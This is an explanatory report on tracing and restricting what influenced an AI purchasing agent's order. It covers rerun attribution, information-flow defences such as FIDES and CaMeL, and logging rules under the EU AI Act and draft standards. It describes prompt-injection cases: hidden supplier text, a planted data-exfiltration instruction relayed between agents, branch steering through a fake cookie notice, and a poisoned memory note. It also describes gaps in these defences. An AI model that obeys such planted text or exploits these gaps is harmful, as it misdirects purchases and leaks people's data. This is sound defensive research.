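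Exact Shapley values are expensive to compute. Each of the ten pages can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. At 93 runs each, the company would need 95,232 runs, or about $19,000 at 20 cents a run. In practice, researchers sample some of the possible orders and report the uncertainty. Shah's tool does this for the steps of a run. In a simulated agent that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, it gave those steps blame scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and a harmless third step almost none. The correct total was 0.91. Testing one step at a time assigned more blame than that in total, which is the opposite of the error in the example with the two web pages.

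Random subsets can also reveal the duplicate pages. If each page has a one-half chance of being present, both are absent in a quarter of the runs, and the fitted weights are 25 points each. If the company removes each page only a tenth of the time, both are absent in one run in a hundred, and it will probably miss the effect. The fitted formula is wrong at the extremes because it adds the two pages' weights together, when either page alone is enough. It predicts that C wins 82.5 per cent of the time with both pages and 32.5 per cent with neither, but the true rates are 70 and 20 per cent.

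Qian and colleagues' score depends on the order in which the agent read the pages. The first page to make the false claim would raise the probability of choosing C, and the second would add almost nothing, so the score would attribute nearly all the influence to the first.

A simpler approach is to group inputs that contain the same claim and remove each group as a whole, much as Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference deletes all the commands from a group of users at once. Testing the two pages as a group would take about as many runs as testing one page. Someone first has to notice that the pages contain the same claim, but they can do that by reading them, without any reruns.

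### Matching sentences without reruns

Hou and colleagues use LMLineage to find documents that a harness can condense. It also traces an agent's output without rerunning the model, by attributing each sentence to the input document with the closest matching passage. This takes about a second per turn on one graphics processor, so a company could use it on every order.

The results look more precise than they are. In one session, LMLineage attributed a sentence 72 per cent to the user's prompt and 28 per cent to the model. The 72 per cent is based on the sentence's similarity to a passage in the prompt, and the 28 per cent is the remainder. Neither figure estimates how the agent would have behaved without the prompt.

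Hou and colleagues tested LMLineage on answers to ten questions in Chinese, with 63 to 70 sentences from each of three models. It identified the right kind of source (the user's prompt, the web or the model's own knowledge) for 66 to 79 per cent of sentences. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence was slower and only 41 to 57 per cent accurate. A web page with thousands of sentences is more likely to contain a close match by chance than a prompt with two or three. When the researchers combined the questions into longer sessions, LMLineage's accuracy fell to 55 to 63 per cent. Its confidence scores were also a poor guide to the correct kind of source. For the two models with published figures, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 45 to 47 points.

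Comparing texts by meaning is closer to testing whether a page supports an action than whether it influenced the action. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction for provenance links in general. The order to C is short and resembles every page that names C, the same overlap that caused NeuroTaint's false alarms. LMLineage would be more useful on the agent's longer reasoning, where it could suggest which pages to remove first.

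### What can go wrong with a rerun

Removing an input can have side effects. If the company deletes the memory note but leaves the heading "Notes from earlier sessions", the agent may react to the empty section. Replacing a web page with an error message is worse, since the agent may conclude that the supplier's site is down. In the study of cloaked pages by Chen, Chen and Karray, refusal notices changed most answers. The company should try two or three neutral replacements of similar length and check whether they give the same result. It should also make the same kind of edit to an item that shouldn't matter, such as a page about office furniture. If that changes how often C wins, the editing itself is affecting the agent.

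The company can't fully recreate the outside world as it was during the first run. It has saved copies of the ten pages the agent read then, but in a rerun without the note, the agent may look for reviews of supplier B and request a page that nobody saved. Fetching that page live returns today's version, and returning an error may push the agent towards a supplier it already knows about. The company should report how many runs requested unsaved pages and whether the result changes when those runs are excluded.

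Some tools also have side effects, and the purchasing agent must not place 1,023 real orders during an investigation. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. A simulated ordering system has to respond exactly as the real one did, or its responses become another difference between the original run and the reruns.

Long runs also diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. One different word at an early step can lead to a different search and then different pages. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore keeps everything before a chosen decision fixed and changes only the context for that decision. This test takes less compute and is easier to interpret, but it can miss influence that arrived earlier. Suppose the note led the agent to write "C looks like the safest option" at step 4. Removing only the note from the context at step 6 leaves that sentence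 in place, and the agent may still choose C because of it. Restarting from before the agent first saw the note captures the whole effect but adds noise. If the full rerun showed a large effect and the test at step 6 showed none, that would suggest the note worked through something the agent wrote in between.

Researchers can reduce the noise by using the same random numbers in both arms, as *TRACER* does with three pairs of runs for each comparison. Shah warns that this is hard once the two contexts have diverged. The method also requires control over the random numbers, which many hosted models don't offer.

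None of these precautions helps with an input that nobody recorded. If the log omits the memory note, the company doesn't know to remove it, and the results depend on how the company restores the agent. If it rebuilds the context from the log, every run lacks the note. C might then win only 5 per cent of the time, which would suggest that the reconstruction is missing something, although the original order could also have been a one-in-twenty event. If the company reruns the live system, the harness inserts the note into every run. C then keeps winning whichever web page the company removes, and the investigator may conclude that the agent preferred C on price. A preference in the model's weights would produce the same pattern, and the company could test for it only by swapping in a different model.

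## Restricting inputs that cannot be traced

The memory note makes the company's reruns unreliable because nobody knows it is there. The company can restrict its agent to the inputs on its list instead of trying to record everything that reaches it. An auditor would then check whether the restriction works, which is easier than searching for inputs that nobody recorded.

### Builds that run in isolation

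Programmers already restrict inputs when they need to know exactly what went into a program. A software build turns source code into something a computer can run, and it can depend on things that aren't listed in its instructions, such as a library that happens to be on one engineer's laptop. Build tools such as Bazel and Nix can run each step in a sandbox, an environment containing only the declared files. If the code needs an undeclared library, the compiler can't find it and the build fails, so the engineer has to declare it. Nix normally blocks network access too. It allows a download only if the instructions already include the hash of the expected result, so the build fails if the file has changed since the hash was recorded.

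The purchasing company could copy much of this. A separate program could fetch and save the web pages, and the agent could then choose a supplier from the saved copies, without network access or shared memory. The agent could not read the memory note or the notes file unless someone declared them as inputs.

A compiler stops with an error when an input is missing, but an agent that can't find B's price may choose among the other three suppliers and report success. The company therefore can't count on failures to reveal the inputs it forgot to declare. Research is also hard to isolate this way, because an agent often learns which page it needs by reading another one.

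Isolation also does not make a declared input safe. A build sandbox will compile a malicious library if the instructions list it, and a sandboxed agent will read hidden text promoting C if one of the saved pages contains it. FIDES and CaMeL let an agent handle untrusted text but limit what the text can affect.

### How FIDES labels data

FIDES attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts, a method called information-flow control. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe the steps:

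1. Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.
2. Anything derived from several pieces of data takes the strictest combination of their labels. Text based on a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. If purchasing and finance staff may read one file, and purchasing and legal staff another, only purchasing staff may read a text that draws on both.
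3. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send a question about the contents to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions.
5. If the model needs to read the contents itself, it can open the variable, but its context then counts as untrusted.
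6. Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. For an order, the policy might require a trusted context and a trusted supplier name but accept untrusted text in the comment field.

Ordinary code performs the last step, so text on a web page cannot create an exception. Bhattarai and Vu compare this kind of separation to how databases stopped a similar attack by receiving commands and user input through separate channels.

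Suppose the purchasing company labels its own price database as trusted, and the web pages, memory note and notes file as untrusted. The model sees the buyer's request, the price list and a set of variable names. If it chooses C from the price list, the order passes the check, and the auditor knows the model chose without reading the untrusted text. If the model opens a web page to read reviews of C, FIDES blocks the order.

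FIDES normally treats the opening system and user messages as trusted, so it would also treat a memory note as trusted if the harness had pasted it into either one. FIDES also assumes that the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it offers no protection against changes to them, and both changed in the week before the order.

An integrity label can be more informative than "trusted" or "untrusted". Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written the data, and these lists merge when data is combined. Such a label on an order would list everyone who could have influenced it.

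### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, has a model write the whole plan before anything untrusted comes in. This model, called the privileged model, reads only the trusted request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan and calls the tools. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text, but it can't call tools or send instructions back to the privileged model.

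For the supplier case, the plan might look like this:

```
prices  = look_up_prices(["A", "B", "C", "D"])
pages   = search_web("reviews of suppliers A, B, C and D")
ratings = ask_quarantined_model("Rate each supplier from 1 to 5", pages)
choice  = cheapest_supplier(prices, ratings, minimum_rating=3)
place_order(choice, quantity=200)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines without access to the pages. If a page contains an instruction to email the company's budget to C, the agent won't send it, because the plan has no line that sends email. But the same page could cause the quarantined model to give C a 5 and everyone else a 1, and the plan would then order from C.

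CaMeL handles this with a second layer, in which the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. By the last line, `choice` carries the tags of both the price list and the web pages. A policy, which is a short Python function, checks the tags and allows or denies the order. A strict policy would deny it because the web pages influenced the choice.

The plan is also useful to an auditor, because its fourth line contains the condition for choosing a supplier. Only the ratings remain opaque.

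### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks fall into four groups. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
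| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES stopped every attack, but its task completion rate averaged 50 per cent across the four groups, compared with 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent.

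The zeros are also partly due to how the researchers chose the labels. AgentDojo doesn't mark which data is untrusted, so they treated a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing a protected agent that may never ask for help with an unprotected one that acts freely. In practice, many agents without labels ask a person before any consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each agent needed. They also built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. These are the results with GPT-5:

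| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The protected agents do better on this measure, but PRUDENTIA is more expensive to run. With GPT-4o it cost between 3.9 and 6.3 cents a task, roughly four to ten times as much as an ordinary agent with labels. That is trivial for a supply contract but might matter to a company that runs millions of small tasks.

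*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that enabling CaMeL's policies halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters in the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), because it writes whole programs where other agents write single tool calls.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on newer models with the policies off, using a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. With Claude Fable 5, 1.5 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and none with it. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, with or without CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rates of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by an average of 13.4 percentage points.

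Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the best models no longer need such protection, since a large public competition found attacks that worked on every frontier model it tested. The low rates also don't help much with judging a record. They show that a model usually ignores planted commands, but the company needs to know whether a page affected a particular order, and a page can do that without containing any command.

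### Spreading labels and approved exceptions

In the second row of the FIDES table, the untrusted label spread from one message to everything the ordinary agent did after reading it, and the agent's success on the Slack tasks fell from 93.3 to 20 per cent. Hiding text in variables slows the spread. Costa and colleagues also mention a method, not used in FIDES, that identifies the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone, so that it inherits fewer labels.

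If a policy would still block a useful action, the agent can ask a person for an exception. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish between approving a single tool call and endorsing a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. Endorsing an email that lists ten jobs takes one decision instead of the ten needed to approve each job separately.

Endorsement saves effort but is riskier, because it covers everything in the text. A buyer who looked at C's web page in a browser and endorsed it would also endorse any hidden text that the browser didn't show. Frequent requests bring a different risk, confirmation fatigue, in which people begin to approve without reading. The PRUDENTIA results don't measure either problem, because no person took part in the tests. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve the legitimate actions and stop the attacks.

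Exceptions also limit how much a company can automate, because a person has to grant them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents, defines levels of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, people approve individual commands or risky steps, while at level 4 they review only the finished result. If a company wants its agent to work overnight at level 4, nobody will be available to grant exceptions.

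Each exception is a point where untrusted material may have entered the decision. Garby and colleagues complain that some systems relax their rules in ways that nobody can see afterwards, so an auditor can't tell an intended exception from a leak. In their system, LLMbda, a program can raise the trust level of data only through an explicit instruction. A company could log every use of that instruction, along with who approved it and the exact text they saw.

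### When untrusted text has to decide

Some tasks require untrusted text to affect the outcome. An agent can't pay a bill without taking the amount from it. Costa and colleagues classed 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with about 43 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks. If the purchasing company had no price database, its agent would have to take prices from the suppliers' websites.

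FIDES can limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. For example, the model could be limited to yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting, and a policy could accept that answer because it carries only one bit. This is sensible for meetings but does little for the purchasing company, since an answer that can name a supplier is enough to send the contract to C.

I think the company would do better to restrict which facts each source can supply. A CaMeL plan could have the quarantined model read each supplier's page separately and return only that supplier's price. C could then win legitimately by quoting a low price. It could also lie about its price, but it couldn't use its page to convince the agent that A had gone out of business.

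Plans can also contain branches, such as "if the page shows a discount, order today, and otherwise wait". Untrusted text can't add a step to such a plan, but it can determine which of the written steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where a plan has to cover many possible states. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

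*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which fixes in advance what each branch may do, including the websites it may contact and the values it may pass to tools. The purchasing company could similarly cap the size of an order and limit it to approved suppliers. That would prevent an order to an unapproved supplier, but C is approved, so an order to C within the cap would still go through. Bhattarai and Vu accept the same limit in their own design, which can block forbidden actions but can't prevent harm from permitted ones.

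### Wrong labels and leftover signals

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. Both FIDES and CaMeL would treat the prompt behind a summary button on C's website as the buyer's own. Labels can also disappear, as in the financial forecast example that Cai and colleagues describe, where FIDES lost track of the document between the two sessions.

A company can reduce these errors by treating data as untrusted unless it arrives through an authenticated route. Mail servers, for instance, can verify the domain an email came from. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might also treat a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injected instructions in it, but they warn that relying on classifiers weakens the guarantee.

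Some influence goes unrecorded even when inputs are labeled correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so it misses implicit flows that work by preventing a change. Suppose a plan sets `c_ok = True`, then changes it to `False` if the web pages report late deliveries by C. If C shows the agent a page with the complaints removed, the variable stays `True` and keeps its trusted label.

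They also found that errors can leak data. CaMeL retries a plan after a failure, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of secret data. Leaking one bit is usually tolerable, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Errors can also influence the agent. In an example run from Kolluri and colleagues, a question to the quarantined model failed, so the planning model opened the untrusted email itself.

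FIDES is not designed to close every such channel. Its formal guarantee for secrets covers direct copying, but not timing or what an observer could infer from the order of tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would rule out most public actions after an agent had read anything secret.

LLMbda provides a stronger guarantee. Garby and colleagues proved that every program written in it satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference, and a computer has checked the proof. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and 2 of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded. The proof ignores whether a program finishes, so a run that stalls can still leak information.

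### Recording or restricting in four settings

The better choice depends on how much the company knows in advance about the task.

| Setting | Cost of recording | What recording leaves open | Cost of restricting | What restricting leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Low, because there are few inputs | Which inputs mattered | Writing the plan and policies once | Errors in trusted sources |
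| Open web research | Page copies, and reruns for disputed decisions | Pages the search never offered | Blocked tasks or frequent approvals | Untrusted text choosing among permitted actions |
| Long-lived memory | A history and a list of readers for every note | What summaries left out, if nobody kept the originals | Labels that stay with each note and everything derived from it | Notes with the wrong label |
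| Several cooperating agents | A separate ledger for each agent, and versions of shared files | Whether one agent's output changed another's decision | Separate channels for instructions and data | Shared memory and messages outside those channels |

A monthly reorder from a price list suits restriction best, because the company knows every legitimate input beforehand. The company can also check the plan before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT translates a CaMeL plan into a map of its possible paths and tests them against rules about order and timing. The company could require every path to an order to include two quotes. If a path breaks this rule, CaMeLoT shows the path to the model, which tries to repair the plan. The method may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

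For open research, I would keep detailed records and restrict only the final step. One agent could read anything but have no ordering tool. A buyer would then read its report and pass a supplier's name to a second agent, which could place the order but not browse. A gateway in front of the ordering system could enforce this separation and keep an independent record of the orders. The web pages could still influence the buyer through the report, so the company would need to keep the report and the pages it drew on.

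Each note in the agent's memory needs both a label and a history. The software uses the label to decide whether the note may affect an order, and an investigator can use the history to check whether the label was right. Notes from before the company introduced labels have neither, so the company should treat them as untrusted. Under a strict policy, the agent could not rely on years of accurate notes about suppliers until someone reviewed them.

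Cooperating agents can undo each other's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to read a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate. They hid an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included a summary of the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email.

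Their fix gives each request two parts, an instruction that the receiving model can read and a set of variables that it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. This stopped every attack in the tests, but it lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The fix works only when agents form a hierarchy and communicate through direct requests. It doesn't cover agents that share a file, as the purchasing agent does with another user's agent, so the company would still need a version history for the team notes file.

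## Stating what the record proves

An auditor, a regulator or a supplier that lost the contract may ask the purchasing company to state in writing what its records prove about the order to C. No law or standard provides the wording. Most current and draft rules require only a log of events, so a company can comply and still be unable to explain the order.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The main legal text is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The first of the three paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The second requires the log to cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring it in use.

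The third paragraph sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, who verified the result, and the input data for any search that found a match. An investigator asking why such a system missed someone might find no copy of the image, because the log doesn't have to include input data from searches without a match.

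Article 12 doesn't require logs to show where an input came from or whether it affected the output, and it allows a system to write its own log. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Buying supplies isn't among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, so the purchasing company would probably be following the article by choice.

The article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant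 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The logging standards behind the Act

Two draft standards supply some of the missing detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, was released for comment as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It requires an organisation to choose which events to log according to risk, explain its criteria in the system's technical documentation, and log the inputs and outputs relevant to detecting those events. Logging other information, such as the use of stored or external data, is optional. The draft does not require logs to record influence, and it allows the component that writes the log to be inside or outside the AI system.

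Under these rules, a company that judged its supplier choices to be low-risk could probably leave out the memory note, provided it justified its criteria. The written criteria would at least let an auditor tell a deliberate omission from a fault.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this work to the AI Act. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, it will contain logging requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The published scope does not mention influence or an independent writer. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that following the European standard will create a presumption that a system conforms to the Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026, and in late September Zhao still listed the international one as a final draft and the European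 one as awaiting approval.

### Drafts written for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working-group draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). As Zhao describes the September 2026 version, it requires tamper-evident audit records that let someone reconstruct what an agent did and with what authority. Its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A record could therefore meet the minimum by showing that the purchasing agent asked to place an order, without naming C.

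Another IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), proposes stricter requirements for who writes the record. The user's software, the agent and each outside service would record their own parts of an interaction, with shared identifiers to link them. The service would log the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. A separate audit store would hold the records, because an agent's own log can't by itself give a third party evidence that nobody can later deny.

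For the order to C, this design would capture the buyer's request, any approvals, changes in the agent's permissions and the ordering system's version of the order. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe the result as a causal chain. Each event passes identifiers to the next, so the chain would show which request led to which tool call but not which web page changed the agent's choice.

The design also lets the software that hosts an agent keep the agent's records itself, if it registers them in an append-only log run by someone else. This option is weak because registration, like a hash chain, can't reveal an event that the host never recorded. The draft is only an individual proposal, and its first version expired on 19 November 2026.

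Two drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover related documentation. Zhao reports that AI 300-1 provides templates for documenting models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work, while AI 200-2 covers evaluations. AI 300-1 could help with the origins of a model's training data, but neither draft is a standard for logging an agent's runs. Zhao has suggested to NIST that a model's documentation should include the matching versions of its tool descriptions, which would help with the tool description that changed the week before the order.

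The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, is the only one of these texts that recommends recording what influenced an agent's decisions. In a companion report on the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log inputs, tool calls and outputs, along with reasoning that covers rejected plans and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions".

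A log can store only the agent's own incomplete account of that influence. The advice is still useful, because an investigator who saw a rejected plan to order from A would know which step to rerun. But a developer who wanted to record the influence itself would have to run those tests and add the results to the record afterwards, marked as inferred links.

### How much a company should record

There is a serious case for recording only events. A purchasing policy might require two quotes, an approved supplier and a manager's signature above a certain amount. An event log with the right fields can show whether the agent followed each rule. The company is responsible for the order regardless of which page influenced its agent, so recording more would add cost and risk without changing who is accountable.

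Nian and colleagues prove that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. For example, a log without supplier names can't show that every supplier was on the approved list. An event log is also not enough when the rule concerns influence, such as a ban on suppliers steering the agent, or when the company wants to prevent a bad choice from happening again.

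People who want independent records have a different concern, that the harness's own log can't be used to show that nothing is missing. Zhao therefore proposes that standards call for each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

A small company may object that it would have to pay for and secure another system, but the added delay can be short. Nian and colleagues report on a checkpoint, built by members of the same research group, that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. The checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. It also raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, each of which could interrupt someone's work. These figures cover only tool calls, not copying and storing everything the model reads.

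The strongest objection to fuller capture is that the copies could contain sensitive data. The purchasing agent's context could include colleagues' messages, confidential prices from C's competitors and perhaps a password. Bengio and colleagues relay a warning from Google that logs become targets for attackers and need their own protection. A second writer creates another copy that attackers could steal. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that fuller capture conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in EU privacy law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They suggest redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but haven't established which would leave enough information for an audit.

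### Metadata-only logs and deletion dates

Some audit logs keep only metadata by design. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway stores each recipient and a hash of each attachment, but not the attachment itself. An auditor can still check that a person approved that exact file for that recipient. Zhao recommends limiting the second writer's record to the fields that the decision rule needs, which works well for claims about actions. A claim about influence also needs the text the agent read, because nobody can rerun the agent without it.

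Hashing also gives little protection when the original is easy to guess. If a field names one of four suppliers, someone who obtains its hash can hash all four names and see which one matches. Adding a secret random string before hashing prevents this, but the company then has to keep the string safe and give it to the auditor.

Deletion dates also limit what the record can prove. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). This duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

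Six months can be too short a time to keep logs for an agent with a memory. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered from C on 14 October 2026, and the note calling C trusted dates from 3 March. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of the March session in early September. It would still have the note, but not the conversation or web page behind it. The company may also lose the chance to test for influence if the provider withdraws the model version that placed the order.

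The purchasing company could use different retention rules for different records. For large contracts, it could keep full contexts under restricted access until the time for complaints has passed. For small orders, it could keep only metadata. For the agent's memory, it makes more sense to keep the text each note was based on for as long as the agent can use the note than for a fixed period. If privacy law requires deletion, the company could delete the note and the text together.

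### A model statement for the order to C

Suppose a proxy copied everything the purchasing agent sent to its model, and the company later reran the agent. A truthful statement about the order could read as follows (all figures are invented).

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Boundary | This statement covers the run that produced one order to supplier C, from the buyer's request until the ordering system accepted the order. It does not cover the model's training or the suppliers' own systems. |
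| Period | 09:12 to 09:31 on 14 October 2026, and the history of the agent's memory since 3 March. |
| Channels captured | The full text of every request to the model. This includes the system prompt, the buyer's request, the tool descriptions, the price list, the extracted text of ten web pages, one memory note and the team notes file. |
| Writers | The security team's proxy copied the requests. The finance department's ordering system recorded the order. The harness wrote the memory history, and nobody else kept a copy. |
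| Reruns | With all inputs present, the agent chose C in 104 of 200 runs. Without the memory note, it chose C in 62 of 200, so the note raised C's chance by an estimated 21 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval: 12 to 30). Without the eight uncited pages, it chose C in 97 of 200, a difference of 3.5 points (−6 to 13). The reruns used saved pages and a simulated ordering system. |
| Not examined | The effects of the edit to the team notes file, the new tool description and the new model version. Text hidden on the web pages, because nobody kept the original pages. |
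| Missing record | The log of the session on 3 March that produced the memory note. |
| Finding | The memory note made an order to C more likely. The records do not show where its wording came from, or whether the agent would have chosen C in this run without it. |

The statement is less reassuring than "our log is complete", but a reader can check or dispute it. Because the purchasing company runs every system named under "Writers", a rival supplier might ask for the model provider's copies of the requests, or for C's own record of the order. The result for the uncited pages also needs its interval, because "we found no effect" would be accurate but would leave out that the pages might have raised C's chance by as much as 13 points.

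Existing templates don't cover all of this. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card with six questions. These cover the actions a system records, the phases of a run it covers, the policies an auditor can check, the chain of responsibility, the protection against tampering and what happens when logs are missing. The card is useful for comparing products, but none of its questions covers what the agent read, so a vendor could answer all six well without mentioning memory.

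Careful wording may also have legal value. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets the AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data and documents. The office can also fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests.

### Testing three shorter claims

Companies usually prefer to state what the record proves in a single sentence. The table rewrites three common versions as claims an auditor could test, and gives a verdict on each based on the invented facts.

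| Claim | Version an auditor could test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Every purchase was logged" | The harness's log contains every order that the agent placed in October, with the supplier and amount | Supported, if the agent could order only through the ordering system |
| "Every source was logged" | The agent's provenance record lists every item of text that the model received before the order | Contradicted |
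| "No outside party influenced the choice" | No text from outside the company, apart from quoted prices, changed C's chance of winning | Undecidable |

For the first claim, suppose the ordering system shows 41 orders from the agent's account in October, and the harness's log has the same 41 with matching suppliers and amounts. A 42nd order that appeared only in the ordering system would contradict the claim, unless an employee could have placed it from the same account. In that case, the claim would be undecidable. The condition in the table also matters, because an agent with a company payment card could buy things without using the ordering system, and the auditor would then need the bank's statement as well.

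The second claim fails because the original provenance record listed only five of the sixteen items in the proxy's copies. The company could correct the record and then use the proxy's copies to support the claim, as long as every model call went through the proxy. If "source" also means where each item came from, even the corrected record wouldn't support the claim, because it couldn't show the origin of the note's wording.

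Taken literally, the third claim is almost certainly false, because C is an outside party and set its own price. If the company reran the agent with C's price doubled, C would presumably win less often, which would contradict the claim. Nobody would object to C's price influencing the result, so the version in the table leaves prices out.

That version is undecidable because the note affected the choice but nobody knows where its wording came from. If the mail system's records showed that the wording came from a summary button on C's website, the auditor would have good grounds to call the claim contradicted. If a backup of the March log showed that a colleague had praised C unprompted, the note would no longer count against the claim. The claim still wouldn't be supported, because another agent's edit to the notes file might have brought in outside text, and nobody has tested the edit's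 effect.

Reruns also can't show that an effect is exactly zero. The company could claim instead that no outside text, alone or in combination, changed C's chance by more than 10 percentage points. The reruns don't yet support that claim for the eight uncited pages, because the interval for their effect extends to 13 points. If the estimate stayed at 3.5 points, about 455 runs with the pages and 455 without would narrow the interval enough. The company would have to do the same for every other item that might have come from outside.

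Redesigning the agent could let the company make a simpler claim without any reruns. If the agent that places orders received only the company's own instructions and tool descriptions, the buyer's request and the price list, the proxy's copies could show that no other text reached its model. The company could then truthfully state that, apart from prices, the model received no text from suppliers during the run, provided the buyer hadn't pasted any into the request. The statement would still have to disclose that the model's training is outside the boundary.
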